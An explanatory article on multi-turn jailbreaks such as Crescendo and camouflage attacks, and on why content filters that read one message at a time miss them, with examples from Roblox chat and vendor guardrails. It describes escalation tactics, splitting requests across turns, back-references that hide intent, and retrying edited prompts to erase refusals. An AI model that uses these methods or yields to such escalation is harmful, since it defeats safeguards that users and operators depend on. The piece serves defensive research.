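# Crescendo and Camouflage: Multi-Turn Jailbreaks and the Filters That Read One Message at a Time

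## What a chatbot's safeguards are and what each one reads

A multi-turn jailbreak is an attempt to obtain prohibited content from a chatbot over several connected messages, each of which may look harmless on its own. Researchers have published dozens of such methods, most of them since 2024. One method, Crescendo, starts harmlessly and escalates in small steps that build on the chatbot's replies. Another, camouflage, places a harmful topic among harmless ones so that the whole looks innocent. Both exploit the difference between the language model behind a chatbot, which works from the whole conversation, and some of the filters around it, which check one message at a time.

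The same mismatch can arise in an office. Over one week, someone asks five colleagues one question each: when Maria gets back from lunch on Friday, whether the large meeting room is free at two, whether Maria can eat nuts, who has the key to the kitchen, and whether anyone owns a string of lights. Each colleague answers what seems an ordinary question. Someone who heard all five would guess that Maria is about to get a surprise party. The colleague who was asked about nuts could think about that question all day without guessing the plan, because it shows only in the five questions together.

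### The path of one message

Companies usually surround a public chatbot's language model with content filters, separate programs that check text and can block it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the order of these checks on Amazon's cloud service. An input filter checks the user's message first. If the message breaks a policy, the user gets a prepared refusal and the system discards any answer from the model. If the message passes, an output filter checks the model's reply. If the reply breaks a policy, the filter replaces it with another prepared text or masks the sensitive parts. Otherwise the user gets the reply unchanged.

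The filters are also AI models, but they classify text rather than write it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the filters for Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. They sort both the prompt and the reply into four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity. An optional classifier gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the user is attempting a jailbreak. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer can only tell from an error entry in the response.

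Some products need checks at other points. Voice models speak while they are still generating a reply, so OpenAI checks the conversation as it unfolds and can interrupt the reply midway. Microsoft offers two further checkpoints, in preview, for agents, which operate other software on a user's behalf. One checks the instruction the agent proposes to send to a tool, and the other checks what the tool returns. The guardrail described in AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* doesn't check either the instruction or the tool's output.

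The model sits between the filters and is itself a safeguard, because its developers train it to refuse prohibited requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists the model's refusals and the classifiers around it as two layers, and adds a third that works offline. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how offline review works in ChatGPT. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can close the account. This layer can take in more text than any other, but a reply may reach the user long before anyone reads it.

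### What each safeguard receives

A process is stateless if it keeps nothing between requests and works only from what the current one contains. Anthropic documents the interface through which other programs reach its Claude models as stateless, so the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each request. In Anthropic's example, a user says hello, Claude says hello back, and the user asks for a description of language models. The request containing that question also contains both greetings.

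Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, an August 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks (the title abbreviates "systematization of knowledge"), express the arrangement formally. Call one user message together with the model's reply a turn. For a single conversation, the reply rₜ at turn t depends on the new message qₜ and on the conversation history Hₜ₋₁, meaning all earlier turns:

rₜ ~ V(· | qₜ, Hₜ₋₁)

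Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}

V is the model. The first line means that V draws its reply from a probability distribution determined by the message and the history. The second line adds the finished turn to the history for the next request. In the same notation, a per-message input filter computes its verdict from qₜ alone, and a per-message output filter from rₜ alone, so neither uses the history.

The model and the per-message filter can both be stateless, but they receive different inputs. The table shows what each one receives when a conversation has reached its fifth message.

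| Safeguard | Text it works from |
|---|---|
| Per-message input filter | Message 5 |
| Model with refusal training | Messages 1 to 5 and replies 1 to 4 |
| Per-message output filter | Reply 5 |
| Conversation-level filter | Message 5 or reply 5, with the four earlier turns |
| Monitoring across conversations | This conversation and others linked to it |

The conversation history is sent with every request, so a filter could check it too, but whether it does often depends on settings. In the older version of its Foundry portal, Microsoft applies the four harm categories and the optional jailbreak check to the latest user message by default. AWS's guardrail checks all the messages sent unless the developer marks certain passages. Most of its checks then cover only those passages. In an example from the AWS guide, a user asks for two pop songs, gets them, and then asks for two heavy metal songs.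 The developer has marked only the last request, so the guardrail skips the earlier exchange about pop songs.

A safeguard sometimes checks only one message, apparently through an oversight. Drupal's *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, a bug report on the open-source web publishing system, describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but check only the last message.

Several deployed moderation systems now read conversation context, according to *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which gives Meta's Llama Guard as an example. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists Llama Guard among systems whose input and output checks run independently and share no state. Both descriptions can be right, because a classifier may reread the whole conversation each time and still pass no warning from the input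 check to the output check. Anthropic closed this gap in its own system by replacing separate input and output classifiers with a single one that judges each reply together with the input behind it, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes. When people tried to break both versions, they found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt in the single classifier, which needs more computation to run.

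### What counts as a jailbreak, and as a success

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to circumvent a model's refusal training and elicit harmful help. Microsoft's 2024 post announcing Crescendo uses the word more broadly for getting past an AI system's safeguards, whether the result is a chatbot that talks like a pirate or one that gives detailed instructions for a crime. Because Microsoft's definition includes the filters as well as the model, two reports of "a successful jailbreak" can describe different events.

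A single-turn jailbreak puts the whole attempt into one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak needs at least two connected turns, so that later messages can use earlier replies. Li and colleagues found 45 multi-turn methods. They also count attempts that coordinate several conversations, but not single messages that contain an invented dialogue.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the prohibited content. The judge is often another language model. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, it gives each candidate output a score sₜ against the attacker's target, and the attempt succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ at any turn up to a maximum N. The success rate therefore depends on the judge, the threshold and the number of turns allowed, as well as on the model under attack. Li and colleagues distinguish this judge from the monitor that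 protects a real product. The judge has an easier task because it is given the target from the start and only has to decide whether the output meets it. The monitor has to infer from the text it receives that there is a target at all.

### How much a safeguard can observe

How much text a filter has for that inference is what Li and colleagues call its observation scope. They distinguish three:

- **Turn:** the safeguard inspects only the current message, the current reply or their immediate context.
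- **Conversation:** it inspects the full history of one dialogue. Li and colleagues call this the session level.
- **Linked conversations:** it can connect several dialogues, or several branches of one, and analyse them together.

Microsoft's default input filter reads one turn at a time. After discovering Crescendo, the company adapted a filter to read the conversation as a whole. OpenAI describes a safeguard with the widest scope of the three, called "safety context", which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI tested Astra with and without it on difficult dialogues about self-harm and violence, in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent.

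A filter needs the widest scope when someone splits a task among separate conversations and combines the answers elsewhere, because no single conversation then contains enough evidence. In the office, this would be like putting the five questions to five different companies. This scope is also the hardest to arrange, since the operator must first be able to tell which conversations belong together.

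Li and colleagues conclude that safeguards confined to a single turn are "structurally insufficient". This seems right for input filters. It is less clear for output filters, because a conversation that began innocently may still end in a reply that is recognisably harmful by itself, which a filter can catch without the history. In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025), two of that method's inventors, report that they know of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks except output filters. The survey's own table is also slightly unclear on this point. It assigns a scope to each mechanism that a method uses, and it lists Crescendo once at conversation scope and once at turn scope.

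A wide scope guarantees nothing, of course. A filter that receives the entire conversation can still misjudge it.

### Two failures that are easy to confuse

A jailbreak gets through when the model complies with a request it should have refused and the filters let the exchange pass. Either failure can happen without the other.

Russinovich and Salem recorded such cases when they tried Crescendo by hand on several chatbots. Their results table marks attempts in which the model produced the prohibited content and an output filter then intervened. To confirm this, they repeated the attempt without the filters, using Google's Gemini Pro model through its programming interface instead of the public Gemini service. Sometimes a filter instead passes a message that it should have stopped, and the model declines to answer. When an input filter blocks a message, nobody learns whether the model would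 have refused it.

Many published figures cover only one layer. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used in the finished product, and says the results measure one layer of several. In its tests of jailbreaks aimed at cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques. The tests did not measure how many of the remaining 8.5% the classifiers would have stopped. Testing a filter on stored transcripts has the opposite limit, because it does not show whether a given model would have complied with the requests.

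Multiplying the model's failure rate by the filter's is not a safe way to estimate how often prohibited content reaches a user, because it assumes that the failures are independent. A conversation that looks innocent enough for the model to comply may tend to pass the filter for the same reason.

### From single prompts to conversations

The first jailbreaks were single prompts that people wrote by hand. Automated methods followed, in which a program searches many variants of a prompt for one that works. Li and colleagues observe that much of this research treated the individual prompt as the unit of attack, and the defences of the time also focused on individual prompts. Microsoft defended against what it calls one-shot jailbreaks with a filter that looked for harmful or malicious intent in the prompt, along with standing instructions on how the model should behave.

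Classifiers became good at that task. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes software that directs requests to different models. The software still uses a classifier as a fast first check for single-turn jailbreak attempts, but adds a second check over the conversation history because gradual escalation can evade the first.

Several groups published multi-turn methods in 2024. Cheng and colleagues described one that leads up to a harmful request over several rounds of conversation. Microsoft's researchers announced Crescendo after warning other AI companies, and another group published the camouflage method Deceptive Delight. In its first attempts at a defence, Microsoft found that its standard prompt filter could not detect an intention to jailbreak, because no prompt was a threat on its own, and that searching for keywords was not enough. The model itself provided little protection, because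 each request asked for only slightly more than it had already written.

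## Why a filter that reads one message at a time misses a request spread over several

Microsoft's standard prompt filter missed Crescendo because of the way such filters decide. The filter gives each message m a score f(m), usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the message is to break a policy. It blocks the message if

f(m) > θ

where θ is a threshold that someone chose in advance. OpenAI's moderation model returns such a score for each of 13 categories of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. A newer service, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, returns only the scores and leaves the threshold to the developer. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a service that screens prompts and replies at one of three settings instead of a numerical threshold. The first flags only near-certain violations, the next adds medium likelihood, and the last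 flags anything even slightly suspicious. Google Cloud warns that the last setting will wrongly flag a lot of harmless text, and advises customers to start with one of the other two. In ordinary use, then, mildly suspicious messages get through by design.

A conversation of n messages passes a per-message filter if its highest-scoring message passes:

max(f(m₁), …, f(mₙ)) ≤ θ

Nothing in this condition depends on how the messages are connected.

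### Five questions about a detective novel

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about a detective novel, and the chatbot may reveal anything except who stole the necklace. An input filter scores each message by how likely it is that the user is trying to learn the ending, with a threshold of 0.50.

A user asks a chatbot who is staying at the hotel (score 0.10) and gets five names. The user asks which of them were at dinner when the necklace vanished (0.20), and the chatbot names three. The user then asks whether the other two could open the safe (0.30), and the chatbot says both could. Next, the user asks where those two say they were (0.35). The chatbot answers that the colonel says he was in bed and the pianist says he was walking on the beach. Finally, the user asks whether the colonel's story is true (0.40), and the chatbot says it is, because the night porter heard him snoring.

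Every message scores below 0.50, so the filter passes all five, and the user now knows that the pianist did it.

Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the total mostly reflects how long the conversation is. The first user's scores add up to 1.35, so the publisher could stop that user by blocking any conversation whose total goes above 1.00. But suppose another reader, who has no interest in the ending, sends twenty messages about the author, the hotel's architecture and the soup in chapter three. At 0.10 each, they add up to 2.00, so any limit low enough to stop the first user also stops this reader.

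The average works better at first, giving 0.27 for the first user and 0.10 for the second. But the first user can scatter the five questions among twenty messages about soup and architecture, which lowers the average to about 0.13. Lowering the per-message threshold to 0.35 would stop the fifth question, but it would also stop someone halfway through the book who is only wondering about the colonel.

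A better formula for combining the scores won't fully solve this. A third user might ask similar questions about five different novels, such as the guests in one and the dinner in another. The scores could be the same five numbers in the same order, yet this user wouldn't learn how any of the novels ends. No calculation based on the scores alone can separate the two conversations, because the filter lost the information about whether the questions concern the same book when it turned each message into a number. A filter that rereads the earlier text can recover that information, but it uses more computing and raises more false alarms.

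### Reference, division and dilution

Some of the information a filter misses is in earlier messages that the current one refers back to. The question about where "those two" were mentions neither the suspects nor the necklace, so a filter that receives only that message has no information about what the two may have done. Such references also affect the model. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan found in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), the paper that introduced Crescendo, that a model complied far more often when the last message referred back to its subject than when it named the subject outright.

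A user can also divide a purpose among messages that are each clear on their own. "Which guests were at dinner?" makes sense without any earlier text and is harmless by itself. Li and colleagues describe a family of attacks that break a prohibited objective into harmless-looking questions. The answers are then combined either by the attacker, as the reader of the detective novel did, or by the model in the course of its own reasoning.

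Dilution can happen inside a single message. If a filter gives one score to a whole text, a short objectionable passage may count for little among many harmless ones. Suppose a crude filter averages the scores of ten sentences. If one sentence scores 0.90 and the other nine score 0.05 each, the text gets 0.135. Real classifiers don't simply average, so the effect of padding has to be measured for each one. Harmless turns before or after the message don't affect a per-message filter, because it ignores them. They can weaken a filter that combines turns, as the soup questions lowered the average.

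Very long texts used to be a simpler way to hide a harmful request, because filters stopped reading at a length limit. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a limit of 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for all filters in May 2025. Since August 2026 the main safety filters have accepted 65,536 tokens, or roughly 262,000 characters. They can now read much longer messages to the end, but may still miss one harmful paragraph among hundreds of harmless ones.

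These problems affect input and output filters differently.

| Source of blindness | Per-message input filter | Per-message output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to earlier text | Strongly affected, since the message may not name its subject | Less affected, since a useful reply usually spells out the substance; short answers are an exception |
| Purpose divided among messages | Strongly affected | Affected if the user assembles the pieces; if the model does, the result appears in one reply |
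| Harmful material among harmless text | Affected if one message mixes the two | Affected if one reply mixes the two |

### Why replies are harder to disguise

A user can word every message innocently but has less freedom with the replies, because a reply without the prohibited information is useless to someone who wants it. In the simplest attacks, Li and colleagues note, the judge scores only the latest reply, so the output filter receives the same text that makes the attack succeed. An attack can succeed with only harmless replies only if the attacker combines several of them.

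In the first manual tests of Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks on Google's Gemini service running the Gemini Pro model, and the model complied with all ten. An output filter intervened on two, a drug recipe and a sex scene, but on none of the three misinformation tasks, which asked for false or slanted articles about climate change, vaccines and an election. Ten tasks on one product from 2024 are weak evidence, but the pattern fits what such filters are designed to detect. The researchers also scored replies with two commercial moderation services, from Microsoft and Google, and neither covered misinformation.

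The large providers' standard categories still have that gap. OpenAI's 13 categories include harassment, illicit advice and self-harm, but not misinformation. Google Cloud's safety filter doesn't list it either, nor does the content filter described in AWS's *Concepts*, a guide to the newer AWS service. The omission is reasonable, because an article with invented vaccine risks can be polite, fluent and free of alarming words, and whether it is false depends on facts outside the text. AWS offers a separate check that compares a reply with a source the developer supplies. This suits a company chatbot that answers from a manual, but a general chatbot has no such source for most of what people ask.

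Output filters also miss content that is harmful only in context. In the reply that revealed the thief, the model said that a porter had heard a colonel snoring. The reply contained no mention of the pianist or the theft, so an output filter would need the four earlier turns to detect the problem. Each reply in the conversation could get through because it gave only part of the answer, and the user put the parts together mentally.

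Russinovich and colleagues point out that replacing letters with symbols makes detection harder. Google Cloud's service also doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters.

A filter can judge a reply correctly but too late to keep the user from seeing it. Chatbots often show a reply while the model is still writing it, but OpenAI's combined generation and moderation returns scores only once the whole reply is finished. An application that displays the text as it is generated has already shown all of it by then. AWS lets developers choose whether the user waits for the guardrail to finish its assessment or starts seeing the text while the assessment continues in the background.

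Output filters can also flag harmless replies. OpenAI warns that a refusal may trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful subject, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions to block.

### Split messages on Roblox

People chatting with one another have found the same weakness, with no chatbot involved. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied a gaming platform popular with children. Their team recorded 336 hours of on-screen chat from public servers of four games and converted the video into about two million text messages. Roblox replaces text that its filter rejects with hash signs before other players see it, so the recordings show where the filter removed text and what it let through. The filter masked at least part of about 88,000 messages, or about 4% of the total.

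To find out how players respond to the masking, the researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users tried altered spellings, code words and numbers written out as words, but most often they spread a message over adjacent lines. In one exchange, the filter masked part of a request for contact details, and the sender then typed the missing word in two pieces, one per line. Both lines appeared on the screen, where anyone could join them. Kaushik and Hasan conclude that splitting a message gets around sentence-level moderation.

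Other conversations did not use this trick. The team divided the chat into 38,856 blocks, mostly of 50 lines, and used a language model to pick out suspicious ones. The researchers then read 440 of these and judged 322 to be unsafe. Some involved attempts to move another player to an outside app with different supervision. The individual lines could be as ordinary as a question about someone's username, and the risk became clearer only from the surrounding conversation. Such an attempt would be difficult to catch by joining neighbouring lines and checking the spelling, because its purpose, more than any word, is spread over several lines.

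The researchers could see the visible chat but had no access to the filter itself, so they inferred that it works message by message. But in one case it masked a phrase rather than a single word, which they take as a sign that it uses context to some degree, consistent with Roblox's own description. It may therefore read more than one line and still fail to connect the pieces. The researchers also chose the 94 users for their many masked messages, so the sample is weak evidence of how common splitting is among players in general.

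The study is good evidence that people with no special knowledge of filters find this weakness by trial and error, especially when they can see which words the filter removed. It is weaker evidence about Crescendo, because that attack also has to get a model to comply.

Kaushik and Hasan recommend that Roblox judge a window of messages together. They admit that doing this continuously for millions of users would take much more computing power, so they suggest reserving a slower model with a longer context for users whose messages the filter has already masked many times.

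### How much history current services read

Cost also influences chatbot filters. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option to run the guardrail on only the latest user message. The stated reason is that this can improve performance and reduce costs in long conversations. A developer who turns it on gets an input filter that reads one message at a time, even though the underlying AWS service accepts more than the latest message.

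Google Cloud is the most explicit of the large providers about filtering one message at a time. Its Model Armor service inspects each prompt and each response independently and keeps no conversation history. The release notes up to October 21, 2026 list several improvements in jailbreak detection but no change to this design. A developer could probably get around the limitation by pasting a whole transcript into one request, since the 65,536-token limit leaves plenty of room, but a classifier meant for single prompts might judge a transcript poorly.

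Google's newest models may have broader protection than this add-on service. According to Future AGI (2026), a company that sells tools for testing and guarding AI applications, Gemini 4 Argon has real-time screening that reads the conversation's context for signs of cyber and biological misuse. If so, the add-on lacks the context that the model's screening has, a gap that multi-turn jailbreaks exploit, but the model's screening covers only certain dangers.

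At AWS, the developer decides how much history the filter receives and can restrict the main guardrail to marked passages. The newer service, which only returns scores, accepts either one message or a whole sequence in order. But a filter that receives all five questions about the necklace could still score them separately and pass every one. It is unclear from the AWS guides whether a sequence is scored as a whole or one message at a time.

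OpenAI's moderation guide is also unclear about how much of a conversation is scored. A developer can submit text on its own and choose what it contains. The developer can also request moderation scores with a generated reply, and OpenAI then returns one set for the model's input and one for its output. A chatbot's input normally includes the conversation history, and the guide mentions tool results that "appear in conversation content", so the input scores probably cover more than the newest message. OpenAI doesn't specify how far back they go.

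Developers can use harmless text to test whether a guardrail connects messages. The example guardrail in AWS's guide bans heavy metal music as a topic. A developer could set up the same ban and ask for a playlist in two messages, worded so that the genre is recognisable only from both together. If the guardrail blocks the request when the messages are combined into a single text but passes it when they are sent separately, it isn't connecting them.

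## Crescendo: escalating in small steps

A crescendo is a passage of music that gradually gets louder. Russinovich and two colleagues at Microsoft gave that name to the jailbreak they made public on April 2, 2024. They revised their paper twice over the next year, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, published it in August 2025.

Russinovich and Salem write that, three months before publication, the team notified the companies whose models were vulnerable: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and their own employer, Microsoft. The companies received worked examples and a tool that automates the attack, and one of them worked with the researchers to improve its filters. Crescendo defeats the safeguards that limit what a chatbot will write. Microsoft pointed out in its announcement that the attack doesn't directly threaten the privacy of the chatbot's other users or the security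 of the system.

### A harmless opening and small steps

A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question about a subject, often one that an encyclopedia could answer. Each later message asks for slightly more than the chatbot has already written, and refers back to the last reply instead of describing the goal. By the end, the chatbot writes something it would have refused if the user had asked at the start. Russinovich and colleagues needed fewer than five messages for most tasks.

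The Crescendo paper compares the method to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A neighbour who would probably refuse to spend Saturday painting someone's fence is more likely to help if first asked to lend a brush, then to give an opinion on the colour, and then to paint the part by the gate. The comparison describes the pattern well, but it doesn't establish that a language model complies for the same reason as the neighbour, who may not want to seem unfriendly.

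The model's own replies supply the details and the objectionable vocabulary, so the user can refer to them without repeating them. This makes the user's messages hard to recognise, even after the method has become public. Developers can add a known single-prompt jailbreak to a filter because the prompt usually contains some telltale text, but a Crescendo message may contain none.

A message that works in one conversation may be useless in another. Russinovich and colleagues took messages that had worked on one model and sent them, unchanged, to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The messages still worked at least 90% of the time for an article about an election, but almost never for an explicit sex scene or a racist manifesto. Some of them referred to text that only the first model had written, so the researchers regard these results as a lower limit on how often reused messages work. Successful attackers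 adapt each message to the latest reply, so a filter that looks for known messages would miss many attacks.

The researchers first ran the attack by hand, on ten tasks and six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. With up to four attempts per task, they succeeded in nearly every case. On services with image generation, they could also get pictures that the chatbot would have refused to draw if asked directly.

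When a chatbot refused, the researchers testing Crescendo usually edited their message and sent it again, which the ChatGPT and Gemini interfaces allow. Editing removes the refusal from the conversation history, so a filter that reads the history would miss it unless the operator keeps a separate record of refusals.

### A swear word in three messages

To find out why small steps work, Russinovich and colleagues experimented on Llama-2 70b. Because anyone can download this Meta model, they could see the probability it assigns to each possible next word.

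The goal was to get the model to write a paragraph containing a common swear word. The attacker first asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the word itself, and finally for a paragraph using "it". In one variant, the attacker named the word in the last message instead of writing "it".

Llama-2 tended to begin refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and agreeable answers with "Sure". The researchers therefore used the probability of "Sure" to estimate how likely the model was to comply.

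| Earlier turns | New request | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | History of the word | 36.2% |
| Opening | History of the word | 99.99% |
| Middle | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Opening and middle | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Opening and middle | Paragraph using the word, by name | Under 1% |

Opening with a general question about profanity, which hardly anyone would want to block, raised the chance that the model would comply with the middle request from about one in three to near certainty. Even when the model had already written a history of the word, the opening raised the chance that it would comply with the last request, two messages after the opening, from 17.3% to 99.9%.

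In the last two rows, the model received the same conversation history and "it" could only mean one word, so the two requests asked for the same thing. Yet the model almost certainly complied with one and almost certainly refused the other. Its training seems to have made it sensitive to the explicit word in the newest message, much like a per-message filter, even though it had the whole conversation.

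These percentages look more precise than the evidence behind them. The 99.99% is the probability that the model calculated for one word after one particular text, not a rate measured over repeated attempts. The first word is also an imperfect guide to the rest of the reply. A reply that begins with "Sure" can turn out to be tame, and one that begins with "I" can go on to say "I'd be happy to" rather than refuse.

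The experiment also covers only one old model and one mild example. Many developers would let a chatbot explain or use a swear word, so a request for one is close to what a model might accept anyway. The same three steps might have much less effect on a request for a dangerous recipe. The researchers also didn't try an opening of similar length on an unrelated subject, so other explanations remain possible, such as the length of the conversation alone.

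The researchers gave the model only the first sentence of the reply before the last request, then the first two, and so on, and measured the chance of compliance each time. It generally rose as they added sentences. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when they deleted it, the chance still climbed to 100%. They kept deleting the most influential sentences and got similar results, so no single sentence was responsible.

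The chance of compliance rose steadily, but it stopped rising if a sentence in the reply reminded the reader that the word was controversial. The model's own text could therefore also work against the attack.

A simpler experiment suggests how ordinary the underlying mechanism may be. The researchers gave Llama-2 a friendly sentence addressed to a man named Frank, followed by the word "You", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a swear word. Llama-2 splits that word into two tokens, so the probability is a product:

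P(word) = P(first token) × P(second token | first token)

The probability rose as the researchers added angrier sentences before "You". Any language model trained on human writing should behave this way, because people who are furious with Frank swear at him more often. The test shows that context makes related words more likely, but it included no request that the model could refuse, so the three-message experiment is better evidence that context can also overcome a refusal.

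### Whether it matters who wrote the earlier text

In the 2024 paper, Russinovich and colleagues attribute the attack's success to a model's tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself". A later experiment by a Microsoft team that included Russinovich and Salem supports the general idea but casts doubt on the claim that the model's own text has a special influence.

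*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside Llama-3-8B, a smaller and newer model. As Llama-3-8B processes text, it turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, called a representation. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell from these numbers whether a token came from a harmful or a harmless reply. On replies to single requests, it was right more than 99% of the time.

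The researchers then applied the classifier to the final replies from five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each reply's wording fixed and varying how many of the preceding turns the model received with it. With more turns, the classifier usually labelled fewer tokens harmful, and adding just one earlier turn generally caused the largest drop. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose consistently.

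The history thus made the same words look more innocent in the model's internal representations. This may explain why the model didn't refuse, since it may never have reached the internal state in which it normally would. An innocent-looking history could in principle also mislead a filter that reads the whole conversation, but the experiment measured only the model under attack, so it doesn't show how often this happens to filters.

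To test the role of the model's own words, Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted the entire conversation into a single user message, so the model received its earlier replies as if the user had written them. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the model generally still complied. In another test, the researchers prevented the model from using its earlier replies while it processed the last one. The share of tokens labelled harmful rose in some conversations but barely changed in others, which suggests that the user's messages had more influence in the latter.

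The content of the earlier replies therefore seems to matter much more than whether the model wrote them. Having the model write them still saves the attacker a lot of effort, because an attacker who pastes in a complete conversation has to write the chatbot's half too, including the information the chatbot was supposed to provide.

Five conversations with one model family are a small basis for a general theory. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that their classifier may have picked up some other difference between the training examples and the Crescendo conversations. They trained it on single exchanges, and a reply at the end of a long chat may differ from those in ways unrelated to harm.

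### Testing at scale

Attacking a chatbot by hand takes time, so Russinovich and colleagues built a tool called Crescendomation that automates the attack. One language model conducts the conversation with the target, and a judge model decides whether a reply has fulfilled the task. Microsoft has included the tool in PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

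Researchers who work on defences also use Crescendo. *PsychoPass* (2026), a study of how to detect multi-turn attacks, used PyRIT to run Crescendo attacks. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) used Crescendomation and the ten tasks from the manual tests to measure how well several kinds of safety training resist attack. These studies used different judges and turn limits from the 2024 tests, so the success rates aren't directly comparable.

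In the main 2024 test, Crescendomation tried 50 tasks from AdvBench, a collection of prohibited requests, on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. It made ten independent runs per task, or 500 per model. The runs succeeded 56.2% of the time on GPT-4 and 82.6% of the time on Gemini Pro. The share of tasks with at least one successful run, which generally rises with the number of runs, was 98% for GPT-4 and 100% for Gemini Pro.

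A single automated attempt works 56.2% of the time. The 98% figure is the share of tasks on which at least one of ten runs succeeded, so it is more relevant to someone worried about an attacker who has time to retry. All ten runs failed on only one of the 50 tasks, which asked for a guide to manipulating a person into suicide. The four rival methods in the comparison also failed on that task.

The researchers then ran 100 random tasks from HarmBench, another collection, on GPT-4. The automated attack succeeded 63.2% of the time on average, and at least once on 91% of the tasks. The researchers later completed the remaining nine by hand, so those failures reflected the tool's limits. A patient person may still succeed where an automated attack scores low.

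Crescendo's success varied a lot between tasks. In a separate test of 15 tasks, it produced an article from the viewpoint of someone in denial about self-harm in every run on every model. Articles about climate change and an election were also easy to obtain, while the explicit sex scene was difficult to obtain from almost all models. Claude 3 and Llama-2 70b refused more often than the others. A version of Llama-2 with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did about as well as the large one.

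In these tests, GPT-4 wrote the attacking messages, judged the results and was itself one of the targets. As a judge, it sometimes marked a reply as fulfilling the task but not as a success, because the content violated safety rules. The researchers added a second GPT-4 judge to review the first one's reasoning and correct such verdicts. They also read the highest-scoring replies themselves to catch attempts that the judges had wrongly counted as successes.

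### Where the advertised 29% comes from

Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points above its closest rival's. In their abstract, Russinovich and colleagues credit Crescendomation with "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4" than other jailbreaks, and a quick reader could mistake the 29% for the gap in percentage points.

The closest rival on GPT-4 was PAIR, a method that keeps rewriting a single prompt until it works. It succeeded in 40.0% of runs, compared with Crescendo's 56.2%. The researchers don't spell out their formula, but they seem to have divided the gap by Crescendo's own rate:

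(56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 16.2 / 56.2 ≈ 29%

The same calculation produces the other three percentages in the abstract. On GPT-4, the weakest rival was Chain of Attack, another multi-turn method. On Gemini Pro, the weakest was again Chain of Attack, and the closest rival was the Contextual Interaction Attack, Cheng and colleagues' multi-round method.

| Comparison | Success rates | Gap in percentage points | Gap divided by Crescendo's rate | Gap divided by rival's rate |
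|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, closest rival | 56.2% and 40.0% | 16.2 | 29% | 40.5% |
| GPT-4, weakest rival | 56.2% and 22.0% | 34.2 | 61% | 155% |
| Gemini Pro, closest rival | 82.6% and 42.4% | 40.2 | 49% | 95% |
| Gemini Pro, weakest rival | 82.6% and 24.0% | 58.6 | 71% | 244% |

The last column shows the increase as a percentage of the baseline, which is what people normally mean by "higher". For example, a shop that sells 56 cakes sells 40% more than one that sells 40. By this measure, the abstract understates Crescendo's advantage, though it overstates it for anyone who reads the figures as percentage points.

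The gap also depends on how well the rival methods performed in this test. One of them, many-shot jailbreaking, fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot answering harmful questions. Its inventors hadn't published their code, so Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt the method, took the examples from another source and used fewer of them than the inventors suggested. On GPT-4, this version reached 37.0% on average and 86% at least once, but the original might have done better.

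### An independent test on newer models

The models in the 2024 tests are now old. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo again, alongside four other multi-turn methods, on 159 HarmBench tasks. Crescendo succeeded on 74.2% of the tasks against GPT-4o but only 24.1% against GPT-5. Against two Llama 3 models, it succeeded on 72.3% and 61.0%.

The fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is large, but its cause isn't clear. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results for commercial models may reflect the safeguards around a model as well as the model's own behaviour. GPT-5 may be better at refusing, its filters may be better at intervening, or both.

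The same study suggests that Crescendo's measured success doesn't depend on a large attack budget. In the first comparison, each method could use up to 50 exchanges with the target. When the researchers cut this to ten, restricted retries and banned fresh starts, Crescendo's success rate barely changed on GPT-5, from 24.1% to 24.8%, and rose on GPT-4o, from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget shouldn't help an attacker, so a difference of about five points between runs may be chance.

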